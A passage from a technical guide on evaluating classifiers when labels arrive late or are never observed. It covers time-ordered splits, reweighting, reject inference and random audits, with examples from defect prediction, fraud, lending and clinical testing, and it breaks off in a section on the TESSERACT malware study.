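In *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data*, Tan (2015) compared cross-validation with time-ordered tests on six open-source projects and one proprietary project at Cisco. The cross-validation split the data at random into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. In the time-ordered tests, Tan trained on earlier code changes, left a gap before the test period and repeated this several times for each project.

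| Project | Precision, cross-validation | Precision, dated tests | Recall, cross-validation | Recall, dated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco project | 55.5% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Linux | 59.0% | 38.9% | 49.0% | 4.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 65.0% | 57.4% | 58.0% | 30.9% |
| Xorg | 69.0% | 42.4% | 62.0% | 15.6% |
| Eclipse | 59.0% | 45.1% | 48.0% | 17.2% |
| Lucene | 58.0% | 46.2% | 46.0% | 21.7% |
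| Jackrabbit | 72.0% | 59.9% | 72.0% | 41.7% |

Tan measured precision of 55.5–72.0% in cross-validation but 18.5–59.9% when testing only on changes made after the training data, an average loss of 18.4 percentage points. Recall fell even more in most projects. In Linux, the share of buggy changes that the model found fell from half to one in 25.

Hindsight probably explains only part of this. In the open-source projects, cross-validation trained each model on roughly 8,000 to 12,000 changes, while the dated tests used about 1,100 to 1,800 on average. A model with six to ten times as many examples should do better even if none of them come from the future. However, Tan made each batch of predictions at the end of its test period, using labels known by then, so the dated tests still slightly favored the models.

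Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues (2019), in *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities*, studied models that predict which source files contain a vulnerability. They compared training on every vulnerability known today with training on only those known at the time. The scores are mean Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is no better than guessing.

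| System | Training labels known in hindsight | Training labels known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| OpenSSL | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Wireshark | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The models for Linux and Wireshark were barely better than guessing when trained only on labels a developer could have had at the time. Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning from What We Know* that a file with no reported vulnerability counts as clean in training, so the model learns that many vulnerable files are safe.

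Their data on the same three systems suggest another likely reason. On average, only about 30% of Linux files changed between one release and the next, compared with more than 70% in OpenSSL and Wireshark, so most files in a Linux test release are identical to files in the training release. If the training labels include future discoveries, the model can do well by matching a test file to its identical copy in the training data, which already has the correct label. This fits the results, since Linux had the highest score when the training labels included future discoveries and the lowest when they did not.

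Splitting the data by date does not solve this problem if the labels still use information that became available later. Sellitto and colleagues tested a model on 95 releases of phpMyAdmin and 71 of Moodle, two web applications. In cross-validation without rebalancing, its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.85 for phpMyAdmin and 0.79 for Moodle. When they trained on three releases and tested on the next, but kept the labels known in hindsight, the model without rebalancing did even better. Its performance dropped only when they used the labels known at each release date, and with rebalanced data the coefficient was negative for some releases. Part of that drop comes from incomplete test labels, so it probably exaggerates how bad the model was.

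Paramitha and colleagues tested whether models improve with more history, as old labels settle and new cases arrive. They trained five models on four vulnerability datasets, with a cut-off at the end of each year. They found no consistent improvement over time and concluded that most of the models were not learning. The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak, because one dataset had only 68 distinct vulnerabilities and a trend test on about ten yearly scores would miss anything except a steady rise. In their main experiment, they also removed from the training data any vulnerabilities discovered after the cut-off. In a live project, that code would have been in the training data, labelled "clean". They tested this harder situation separately.

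Developers can partly work around wrong negative labels. Garg and colleagues trained a model only on files with known vulnerabilities, contrasting the code before and after each fix, and ignored files that were only presumed clean. With the labels known at the time, the model reached an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.39, more than three times the average of the existing methods they compared it with.

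### When a short waiting time is good enough

Song and colleagues reached a much more reassuring result about late labels. They used the first 5,000 changes in each of 13 projects, whose true labels were almost certain. They then labelled these changes as if they had collected the data at the time of the last change, using waiting times of 15, 30, 60 and 90 days, and compared the estimated score with the true one. With a 15-day wait, about 30% of the defect-inducing changes had the wrong label. Yet the error in the estimated score was always below 3 percentage points, and the median was below 1. The choice of waiting time made no significant difference.

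This does not contradict Tan or Jimenez and colleagues, who let labels from the future into the training data. In all their runs, Song and colleagues trained the model only on labels that would have existed at the time. They examined how much missing confirmations damage the *test* labels.

Their result applies to retrospective evaluation, in which someone reads all the labels in a long record on one day. With a 15-day waiting time, the newest negative is 15 days old, but people have had three years to find the defects in a change made three years earlier. Continuous evaluation, which tracks a model during use, labels each change as soon as the waiting time is over and doesn't correct the label later. In an earlier study of the same projects, Song and Minku found that about half of the defect-inducing changes were mislabelled after 15 days under this procedure, and that the choice of waiting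 time did affect how accurate the estimates were.

In continuous evaluation, shorter waits usually gave better estimates, even though they produced more wrong labels. With a 90-day wait, an estimate of the model's current performance is based mostly on changes at least 90 days old, and both the project and the model may be different by now. In a retrospective study covering years of data, the same wait excludes only a small part of the record at the end.

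The retrospective errors looked small partly because Song and colleagues used the G-mean, the square root of recall × (1 − false-positive rate), which leaves out precision. In the running example, suppose people have confirmed 600 of the 1,000 positives, and the model flagged 80% of both those 600 and the 400 not yet confirmed. Counting the unconfirmed positives as negatives lowers the G-mean only from 0.872 to 0.870, but it lowers precision from 13.9% to 8.3%. A short waiting time may therefore be fine for a retrospective study that reports recall and the false-positive rate, but the finding doesn't show that it is fine for one that reports precision or F1.

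### Estimating results before the labels are complete

Sometimes waiting for every label is impractical. Advertisers want models trained on this week's clicks, but a conversion, such as a purchase, can follow a click by up to a month. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, Chapelle (2014) therefore modelled the delay as well as the outcome. He used logistic regression for the probability p(x) that a click with features x ever leads to a conversion. For clicks that do, he assumed that the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ(x), so the probability that the conversion has not happened after t days is e^(−λ(x)t).

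A conversion seen d days after the click then contributes p(x) λ(x) e^(−λ(x)d) to the likelihood. A click with no conversion after t days contributes

1 − p(x) + p(x) e^(−λ(x)t).

The term 1 − p(x) covers users who will never convert, and the rest covers users who will but have not done so yet. The developer fits p(x) and the delay part together by choosing the weights that make the observed data most probable. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that the developer then discards the delay part and predicts with p(x).

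The same formula shows how quickly an unconfirmed case becomes a credible negative. If a click has a 5% chance of conversion and the average delay is ten days, then after ten days without a conversion, the chance that one is still to come is 0.05e⁻¹ / (0.95 + 0.05e⁻¹), or 1.9%. After 30 days it is about 0.3%. The model can therefore learn from recent clicks without treating them all as negative.

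The exponential curve is a convenient assumption that may not fit. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) instead learns the curve's shape from the data, and its model predicted conversions better than the exponential version on a real dataset. When delays last years, as with software defects, an error in the tail of the curve would matter more because many of the positives are there.

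Weighting is simpler and works for test scores too. If F(a) is the share of positives that people have confirmed by age a, each confirmed positive of that age counts as 1/F(a) positives. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) uses weights based on a similar idea in training, and its method beat an existing one in offline and live experiments.

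In the running example F(60) is 0.6, so the evaluator divides the 600 confirmed positives by 0.6 and gets the correct total of 1,000. But the 540 flagged ones become 900, which gives a precision of 15.7% and leaves recall at 90%. A single weight can't correct for the fact that people confirmed the flagged positives sooner. Separate weights can, if old months show that after 60 days people have confirmed 67.5% of the flagged positives and 30% of the missed ones:

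- 540 / 0.675 = 800 flagged positives
- 60 / 0.30 = 200 missed positives

This restores the true recall of 80% and precision of 13.9%, but the correction is accurate only if the old curves still apply. If the bank has since introduced phone alerts and customers now confirm 75% of frauds within 60 days, dividing by 0.6 gives an estimate of 1,250 positives when there are really 1,000. Weighting also can't recover the kinds of positive case that nobody ever confirms.

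Another option is to use a proxy outcome, an earlier event that tends to occur in the same cases as the outcome of interest. A lender that predicts default within a year could look at which borrowers miss two payments in the first three months. It should first check older loans to see how closely those missed payments were linked to default. Suppose 70% of the borrowers who missed two early payments went on to default, but these defaults were only 40% of the total. The proxy would then be a reasonable test of how well a model spots early trouble, but the lender would learn almost nothing about how well the model identifies borrowers who pay for eight months and then stop.

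The lender can also score its old loans with several candidate models and check whether the proxy and actual defaults rank the models in the same order. If they do, the proxy is good enough for a provisional choice between new models. Once the year is over, the lender should evaluate the chosen model again on actual defaults.

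## Deal with outcomes that are never observed

Late labels arrive if you wait long enough, but some labels never do. A lender that refuses a loan can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Selective labels are outcomes observed for only some cases, depending on earlier decisions or on the model itself.

An outcome can go unobserved for three common reasons. Sometimes the decision prevents it. An applicant who is refused a loan cannot default on it, and a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot miss a court date. Sometimes staff investigate only the cases that a model flags. And sometimes a positive goes undetected and is recorded as a negative, as when a cardholder overlooks a small fraudulent charge and the bank counts the payment as genuine. An evaluator needs to know which of these applies, because they distort the scores in different ways.

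### How each cause changes the scores

In the running example, the model flags 5,750 of 100,000 cases and catches 800 of the 1,000 positives. Consider three ways in which the evaluator might lose some of the outcomes:

- An older rule refuses 10,000 of the cases, including 600 of the positives. The new model would have flagged 560 of those 600 and 2,950 of the 9,400 refused negatives. The evaluator scores it on the 90,000 accepted cases.
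- Staff check every flagged case and no others, and the evaluator scores the model on the checked cases.
- Nobody ever detects 300 of the positives, of which the model flagged 240. The evaluator counts all 300 as negatives.

| | True value | Refused cases missing | Only flagged cases checked | Undetected positives counted as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1.0% | 0.44% | 13.9% | 0.7% |
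| Recall | 80% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Precision | 13.9% | 10.7% | 13.9% | 9.7% |

When refused cases are missing from the evaluation data, the new model looks worse than it is because the old rule has already removed the positives that were easiest to spot. This depends on the new model and the old rule agreeing about which cases are risky. If the old rule had refused cases at random, the measured recall and precision would be about right.

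When staff check only flagged cases, the positives the model missed are not in the data. Precision is still correct, but recall is meaningless because it would be 100% even for a model that flagged cases at random.

Undetected positives distort precision and recall in the same way as measuring them before all the labels have arrived, except that waiting longer doesn't help. Recall is correct in the table only because the model flagged 80% of the undetected positives, the same share as for the detected positives.

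Card fraud usually combines the last two problems. Suppose investigators determine the outcome of all 5,750 flagged cases, and cardholders report 120 of the 200 frauds that the model missed. Precision is then correct, but recall is measured as 800 / 920, or 87%, when it is actually 800 / 1,000, or 80%. The 80 unreported frauds also make it harder for a new model to replace the old one, because any that the new model flags count as false alarms.

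### The same model with different labels missing

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a model that gave each of 10,000 cases its true probability of being positive. About half the cases were positive. The researchers then hid some of the labels in different ways and recalculated the scores.

| Labels the evaluator sees | Recall | Precision | ROC AUC | PR-AUC |
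|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Mostly those of hard cases | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mostly those of easy cases | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| All negatives and half the positives | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| All positives and half the negatives | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The ROC AUC of this model ranges from 0.68 to 0.91. When missingness depended only on the features, every score in the table was wrong, but calibration was still correct. When missingness depended on the outcome, recall and ROC AUC were correct, but precision, PR-AUC and calibration were wrong. An evaluator who sees only the remaining labels usually can't tell which situation applies, so no measure is safe to use in every case.

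### When a model removes its own easiest cases

Corbin and colleagues also studied what happens after deployment. Doctors order many blood tests whose results are easy to predict, and a model could advise them to skip those. The team trained a separate model for each of three tests (hematocrit, troponin I and sodium) to predict whether the result would be abnormal. Each model was trained on 10,000 orders a year from Stanford's medical records for 2015–2018 and evaluated on 10,000 orders from 2020. Abnormal results made up 27% to 79% of orders, depending on the test, so they were not rare.

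They then simulated an alert that appears whenever the model's predicted probability is very high or very low. If the doctor follows the alert and skips the test, the hospital never gets a label. The tests that go ahead are mostly those with intermediate predicted probabilities. In the simulation, ROC AUC on the observed results was up to 20% below its true value, although the model had not changed. A monitoring team could easily mistake this drop for deterioration and switch off a model that still works.

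They propose withholding a small random share of the alerts, say 5%. Doctors run those tests as usual, and each result counts twenty times (1 / 0.05) so that the sample represents all the alerts. The team simulated each setting 1,000 times, and the weighted ROC AUC recovered the true value at every alert threshold and withholding rate they tried. However, the estimate is less stable because it relies on fewer results. If the model would raise 6,000 alerts, about 300 test results must represent all of them, and withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate even less stable.

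Some doctors ignore alerts and order the test anyway, which also produces labels. Corbin and colleagues advise against relying on these labels, since doctors may overrule an alert for reasons that aren't in the medical record. With random withholding, the hospital knows the exact probability of seeing each label because it chose it.

Because the probabilities were known, the weighted estimate was bound to be right on average. The simulation adds measurements of the bias and the loss of stability. It used past orders, so it can't show how doctors would react to such a system.

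### The feedback loop in card fraud

Fraud investigators label the riskiest payments and leave the rest unchecked. A classifier's ranking determines which cards they check, and the next day's classifier learns from their labels and from others that arrive later. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues modelled this loop on data covering 432 days between September 2013 and May 2015. In their simulation, investigators check up to 100 cards a day and look at all recent payments on each one, so one alert can produce several labels. All other labels arrive after a fixed delay of 7 or 15 days.

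The checked payments are a poor sample of all payments because they are the ones the previous classifier flagged as suspicious, and they contain far more fraud. In the 2014–2015 data, a classifier trained only on investigators' findings had a ROC AUC of 0.87, against 0.94 for one trained only on the delayed labels. But 32% of the 100 cards that the first classifier ranked highest each day were fraudulent, compared with 25% for the second. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities raised this to 37%. Training one classifier on both kinds of label gave only 25%, because the delayed labels far outnumbered the investigators' findings.

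Precision among the 100 checked cards is the only score the bank can both calculate quickly and trust. Any score that requires the total number of frauds has to wait for disputes, and even then it leaves out frauds that no one noticed. Unnoticed frauds are also labelled legitimate in these experiments.

A loop of this kind can also make a model increasingly wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a setting where people react to the model and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for those whose score passes a threshold. Training only on the people who pass can produce a model arbitrarily far from the stable one, which remains the best choice after people react to it.

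### Checking a random sample of unflagged cases

The most reliable way to find out what a model misses is to investigate a random sample of the cases it did not flag. This works as long as the investigations reveal the true outcome and staff check the sampled cases without replacing inconvenient ones. It requires no assumptions about the model or about why labels are missing.

The difficulty is the number of checks. In the running example, 200 positives are hidden among 94,250 unflagged cases, a rate of about 0.2%. A sample of 1,000 would contain two on average, and there is a 13.5% chance that it would contain none. To estimate a rate p within a relative margin r, with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about

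n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

checks. With p = 0.002, this gives:

| Random checks | Positives expected | Margin on the number missed | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,700 | 15 | ±50% | 73–89% |
| 30,700 | 61 | ±25% | 76–84% |
| 192,000 | 384 | ±10% | 78–82% |

The margin depends almost entirely on how many positives the audit finds, so auditing rare events takes many checks. The formula is only approximate when the audit finds as few as 15 positives. An audit of a single month would need somewhat fewer checks than the table shows, because the sample would include a sizeable share of that month's cases.

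The first row is probably enough for most purposes. With an error of 50% in the number of missed positives, recall is still between 73% and 89%, which is enough to show that a reported 95% is wrong. Even so, 7,700 checks would occupy a team that handles 100 cases a day for 77 days. At five checks a day, the team would need more than four years, and the fraud would have changed long before then.

Sampling more heavily where positives are likely reduces the number of cases to check. Suppose the 10,000 unflagged cases with the highest scores contain 150 of the 200 missed positives. An evaluator who draws about 37% of the sample from those cases and the rest from the other 84,250 needs a little over 40% fewer checks than with simple random sampling for the same margin of error. The evaluator must then weight each group's results by the group's size. If the scores predict positives poorly, the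 estimate is still correct on average but has a wider margin of error.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, since each one they check takes the place of a suspicious one. A bank could instead text the sampled cardholders, which costs much less. People who don't reply may differ from those who do, though, so the bank should phone at least some of them.

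To check a random sample of refused applications, a lender has to grant the loans. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted normally. The true rate of bad loans was therefore 1.7 times the rate suggested by the company's ordinary records, and finding this out involved making about 1,300 bad loans.

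### Weighting by the chance of being observed

Without a random sample, the evaluator can estimate how likely each case was to get a label and give more weight to labelled cases of kinds that rarely get one. If the lender accepted one in four applicants of a certain type, each accepted applicant counts four times.

Reweighting the labelled cases works only if the data record everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of case had some chance of getting a label. If a lender always refuses people with a court judgment against them, for example, there are no accepted applicants with judgments to give more weight to.

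Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the method to a new site where the evaluator has features but no outcomes, such as a hospital considering a model from elsewhere. They combine weighting with a second model that predicts how large the error will be for each kind of patient. They compared four estimates of the average error, including their own, using real intensive-care records and simulated outcomes. Theirs was the least biased at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital. But when they let an unrecorded factor influence both the outcome and the chance of a label, every method became more biased as that influence grew. They also point out that evaluators can't directly test for such a factor with the available data.

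Hidden factors can make a model rank untested cases worse than guessing would. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients who had all undergone catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among such patients, the models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass with a ROC AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among emergency patients whom doctors had not tested, the same models had a ROC AUC of 0.38 to 0.48 for serious cardiac events within 30 days. Guessing would give 0.5, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

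The reversal probably comes from how doctors choose whom to test. They send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. The models therefore learn from tested patients that some normal-looking ECGs go together with disease, although a normal ECG is a good sign among untested patients. In a simulation of this process, the reversal still occurred with weights based only on the model's input, but not with weights based on the true selection probabilities, which took into account what only the doctor knew.

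The comparison is imperfect because the outcome for untested patients differs from the one the models learned to predict, and serious cardiac events can have other causes. But all three models also did worse than chance at predicting death among untested patients, so the choice of outcome alone is unlikely to explain their poor performance.

Weighting failed in a different way for Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, who used it to correct the training data from investigators. Of the 100 cards selected each day, 26% were fraudulent with weighting and 32% without. The payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be checked, so they received the smallest weights and the classifier learned less from them. Part of the difference may be because the weighted version used another kind of random forest. Weighting did help when the team randomly selected payments above €500, where the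 chance of a label depended on a recorded feature.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When several people make the same kind of decision, the more lenient ones approve some cases that the stricter ones would reject, so the outcomes of those cases can be observed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use this in a method called contraction. Suppose a lender assigns applicants to loan officers at random, and the most lenient officer approves 90 of every 100. To evaluate a model that would approve only 70, the evaluator starts with those 90 loans, removes the 20 that the model scores as riskiest, and counts how many of the other 70 defaulted. The evaluator can then compare the result with the default rate of officers who approve 70% themselves.

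The method needs only recorded outcomes, and it works even if officers rely on impressions they never write down. Applicants must be assigned to officers at random, because an officer who receives safer applicants will look both lenient and successful. The method also can't evaluate a model that would approve more than 90% of applicants, and it uses only the most lenient officer's cases, which may be too few when defaults are rare.

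If all the officers refuse the same kind of applicant, we can't learn how those applicants would have turned out by comparing the officers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest treating such agreement as evidence that the decision was right and adding those cases to the data with the label the decision implies. This is reasonable for an obvious medical emergency, but it would be a bad idea for borrowers whom every bank has refused out of habit.

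### Reject inference in credit scoring

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version labels all of them as bad. In the Monedo data, this gave a ROC AUC of 0.668 on the randomly approved loans, compared with 0.798 when refused applicants were ignored. Of the methods Kozodoi and colleagues tried, their own performed best. It labels only refused applicants who are neither too different from the accepted ones nor too similar to them, and it raised the ROC AUC modestly, from 0.798 to 0.817.

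Reject inference helped much more in evaluation. Kozodoi and colleagues gave each refused applicant a random label, using the default probability from an existing scoring model, then calculated the score on accepted and refused applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. The randomly approved loans showed how far each estimate was from the truth:

| Method | Typical error in ROC AUC | Typical error in the bad rate among approved loans |
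|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.123 | 0.036 |
| Weight the accepted applicants | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| Give refused applicants random labels | 0.011 | 0.013 |

Ignoring the refused applicants can be much worse than this. In a simulation by the same team, 21% of the loans a new model approved went bad, but the estimate from accepted loans alone was 1.4%.

The method assumes that the existing model's probabilities are roughly right for refused applicants, whose repayment or default was never observed. In the simulation, even badly distorted probabilities gave better estimates than leaving these applicants out. An evaluator shouldn't take the probabilities from the model under evaluation, because the invented labels would then agree with its predictions by design. The Monedo results may not apply to rarer outcomes, because two-thirds of the randomly approved loans went bad.

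Similarly, when doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment after a cardiac arrest, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses labels based on experts' judgements of what would have happened. The accuracy of these labels depends on the experts, who may share the pessimism that led to the withdrawal.

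### Bounds when no assumption is safe

If none of these assumptions is believable, the evaluator can still work out the best and worst possible results. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for cases where decision-makers, such as judges, know things the data don't record. It gives exact estimates only under the same two assumptions that weighting needs.

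Ranges calculated without assumptions about the unobserved outcomes are often too wide to use. When staff check only flagged cases, the 94,250 unflagged cases could all be negative or all be positive, so recall could be anywhere from 0.8% to 100%. A mild assumption narrows this range a lot. If 2% of the flagged cases just above the threshold were positive, and the evaluator assumes that the rate below the threshold is no higher, then the model missed at most 1,885 positives and its recall is at least 30%.

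A small audit would narrow the range further without relying on that assumption. If staff checked 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged cases and found two positives, the 95% range for recall would be 54% to 97%.

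## Split by time, and keep both classes in the same period

Splitting cases randomly into training and test sets gives a model several kinds of help that it won't have in use. The vulnerability models of Bullough's team and the defect models that Tan studied both scored much lower when the test cases came after the training cases than they did with a random split.

### What a random split gives away

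Fraud often comes in campaigns. Suppose a gang makes three fraudulent payments with the same trick, and a developer randomly splits the pool into 80% training and 20% test data. If one of the three lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. For a campaign of ten payments, it is almost 100%. To catch the test payment, the model then only has to recognise a trick from its training data. In use, the model has no example of a new campaign until someone confirms the first fraud and the bank retrains the model. When labels are late, more of the campaign's payments arrive before then.

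A random split also lets the model learn from the future. In a pool covering 2022 to 2024, more than half of the training data is newer than a test payment from March 2023. That newer data may include later variants of the same attack and words that nobody was using in March 2023, such as the name of a new hacking technique. The training labels may also have arrived after March 2023, and this alone can raise a score a lot, as it did for the Linux kernel models.

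A random split can also separate near-duplicates. A customer may make two almost identical payments a minute apart, and one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets that researchers use to compare methods for tabular data (data in rows and columns). Eleven had leaks caused by preparation errors, near-duplicate rows or unsuitable splits. Another 53 contained cases collected over time, so drift might affect them, but only 15 datasets had the timestamps needed to split them by date.

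Splitting by date can leave related records on both sides of the cut-off, such as payments from a customer who pays every week. That is usually fine, because the live model will also score payments from customers in its training data. But if the model is meant for a new bank or hospital, the evaluator should hold out whole banks or hospitals. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, calls this a grouped split. On two datasets that needed a grouped split, using a random split instead changed the ranking of methods a lot. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.49 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other, where 1 would mean the same order.

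### Train on the past, leave a gap, test on the future

Suppose the waiting time is six months and the developer trains the model on 31 December 2024. The dates then follow:

1. **Training cases end on 30 June 2024.** These are the newest cases with six months of follow-up. The developer uses their labels as they stood on 31 December.
2. **July to December 2024 is the gap.** Most of these cases don't have a settled label yet.
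3. **The test covers January to June 2025.** It includes every case the model would have received, positive or negative.
4. **The evaluator reads the test labels from the end of December 2025.** By then even a case from 30 June 2025 has had its six months.

The result comes a year after training. An evaluator with older records can choose an earlier training date and get the answer at once.

Shortening the gap would make the test less realistic, because the live model has the same gap. For card payments, the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* uses a one-week gap, which it calls simplistic.

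The rule for training labels given earlier would include any frauds from July to December that the bank has already confirmed. Keeping them without the unconfirmed payments from those months would make the newest part of the data all fraud, as it would in a test set. The model might learn that anything typical of autumn 2024, such as payments to a newly opened shop, is a sign of fraud. The simplest solution is to leave these frauds out, although this loses the most recent examples. A bank that needs them should also include the unconfirmed payments from the same months and use a delay model that allows for frauds not yet confirmed.

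### Repeat the test on rolling windows

One test period may be unusually easy or hard, so the evaluator should repeat the procedure at several dates:

| Training date | Newest settled case | Test period | Labels complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023 | 31 December 2022 | July–December 2023 | End of June 2024 |
| 31 December 2023 | 30 June 2023 | January–June 2024 | End of December 2024 |
| 30 June 2024 | 31 December 2023 | July–December 2024 | End of June 2025 |
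| 31 December 2024 | 30 June 2024 | January–June 2025 | End of December 2025 |

Only the first two tests had complete labels when the developer trained the last model. The developer can use those two to choose that model's settings, but not the third, even though the third test period had already ended.

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies* calls this method prequential validation and uses the repeated tests to calculate confidence intervals. These intervals are rough because the training sets overlap and there are only four tests, so the evaluator should report the score for each period as well as the average. Tests that go too far back are also less useful. *Beyond IID* skips any date that would leave less than half of the original data for training, because the resulting model would be too different from the one people would actually use.

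The evaluator should retrain as often as the live system does. In the table, test cases are up to a year newer than the newest training case. If the bank retrains every month, the cases it scores are never more than about seven months newer, so testing one model for half a year would make the system look worse than it is.

Each new training set can keep all the old cases or drop the oldest ones. Dropping them can make predictions worse, even when there is drift. Cabral and Minku, in *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction*, describe earlier work in which methods that discarded old code changes predicted defects less well than methods that handled drift in other ways. Old patterns may come back, for example when a project returns to a kind of work it did years before. Labels also need updating between windows. In Cabral and Minku's procedure, a change first added to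 the training data as clean is added again as defect-inducing if someone later finds a defect it caused.

Testing on a single period can be misleading. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) predicted daily dust levels in a Spanish city one to seven days ahead, using XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, and a naive forecast that repeats the latest measurement. When they trained XGBoost on 2017–2022 and tested it on 2023, it had 23–30% less error than the naive forecast at every forecast length. They then ran 47 monthly tests from 2020 to 2023, retraining each time. In these tests, XGBoost's next-day forecasts had 19% more error on average than the naive ones and failed to beat them in 34 of the 47 months. XGBoost was still better five to seven days ahead.

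SARIMA, an older statistical method, beat XGBoost at every range in the monthly tests. The title slightly overstates the result by claiming that the rankings reversed, because the team reports no SARIMA result on the single split. The earliest monthly models also had much less training data. Even so, someone who had seen only the 2023 test would have been far too confident about next-day forecasts.

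### How late labels make the positives older

Late labels cause another problem when a developer pools several years of cases. Suppose the same number of positives occur in each of four years. At the end of the fourth year, people have confirmed 100%, 100%, 90% and 40% of each year's positives, from oldest to newest. Each year's share of the pooled positives is its confirmed percentage divided by the total, 330%.

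| Year | Positives confirmed | Share of pooled positives | Negatives drawn evenly | Negatives from last year only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 100% | 30.3% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 30.3% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% | 27.3% | 25% | 0% |
| 4 (newest) | 40% | 12.1% | 25% | 100% |

The positives are now older on average than the negatives, although the events themselves have not changed. A model could ignore every feature except the year and give older cases a higher score. Its ROC AUC would be the probability that a random positive is older than a random negative, plus half the probability that both come from the same year.

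With negatives drawn evenly, a positive from year 1 is older than 75% of the negatives, one from year 2 is older than 50%, and one from year 3 is older than 25%. The chance of a tie is always 25%. So the ROC AUC is

0.303 × 0.75 + 0.303 × 0.50 + 0.273 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57.

If all the negatives come from the last year, every positive from the first three years is older than every negative, and only those from year 4 tie:

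0.879 × 1 + 0.121 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94.

The second situation could easily arise at a bank that keeps its fraud files for years but deletes ordinary payments after twelve months. A developer there could report a ROC AUC of 0.94 for a model that ranks cases only by their date. A random split would not reveal the mistake, because the fraud cases would be older on average than the ordinary payments in both the training and test sets. In use, all the cases scored on a given day have the same date, so the model could not rank them and its ROC AUC would be 0.5.

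Deleting the date column isn't enough, since other features give the date away. A CVE number contains a year, account numbers usually rise over time, and software versions change. The developer has to change which cases go into the pool:

- Leaving out the fourth year, whose labels are the least complete, lowers the date's ROC AUC from 0.57 to 0.51.
- For training, drawing one negative from the same month as each positive lowers it to 0.50. Some recent negatives will still be positives that nobody has confirmed, so this doesn't replace the waiting time.
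- For testing, the evaluator takes all cases of both classes from the same period and follows each one for the same length of time.

### Try to predict the class from the date

A simple check for this problem in an existing dataset is to train a small model with the date as its only input and calculate its ROC AUC on held-out cases. The model should be able to learn any pattern over time, because the positives may be concentrated in the middle years rather than at one end.

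If the date doesn't help predict the class, the AUC should be close to 0.5, with a standard error of about √((n + m + 1) / (12nm)) for n positives and m negatives in the held-out set. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is 0.013, so an AUC of 0.57 would be strong evidence that the two classes differ in date. With 100 of each, the standard error is 0.041, and an AUC of 0.57 could be due to chance.

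A high result can occur without any mistake, because if fraud really did become rarer, older cases are more likely to be fraudulent. But the date still can't help the model rank payments made on the same day. The evaluator should therefore also calculate the real model's ROC AUC separately for each month and compare the average with the pooled figure. If the pooled figure is much higher, part of the model's score probably comes from telling old cases from new ones. ROC AUC can't be calculated for a month that contains only one class, and such months are a warning about how the developer built the dataset.

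Researchers have made this mistake when testing membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a given text was in a language model's training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) examined a test set of scientific papers in which the two classes covered different periods. The best published attack had a ROC AUC of 0.678. A method that only searched the text for dates, without using the language model, got 0.723.

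### TESSERACT: the same malware detectors with different splits

The best-known experiment on these problems concerns malicious Android apps. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked why published malware detectors reached F1 scores as high as 0.99 when malware was still a serious problem. They collected 129,728 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016, of which 12,735 (about 10%) were malware. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. Malware made up between 8% and 12% of the apps in each month.

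The team proposed three constraints for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
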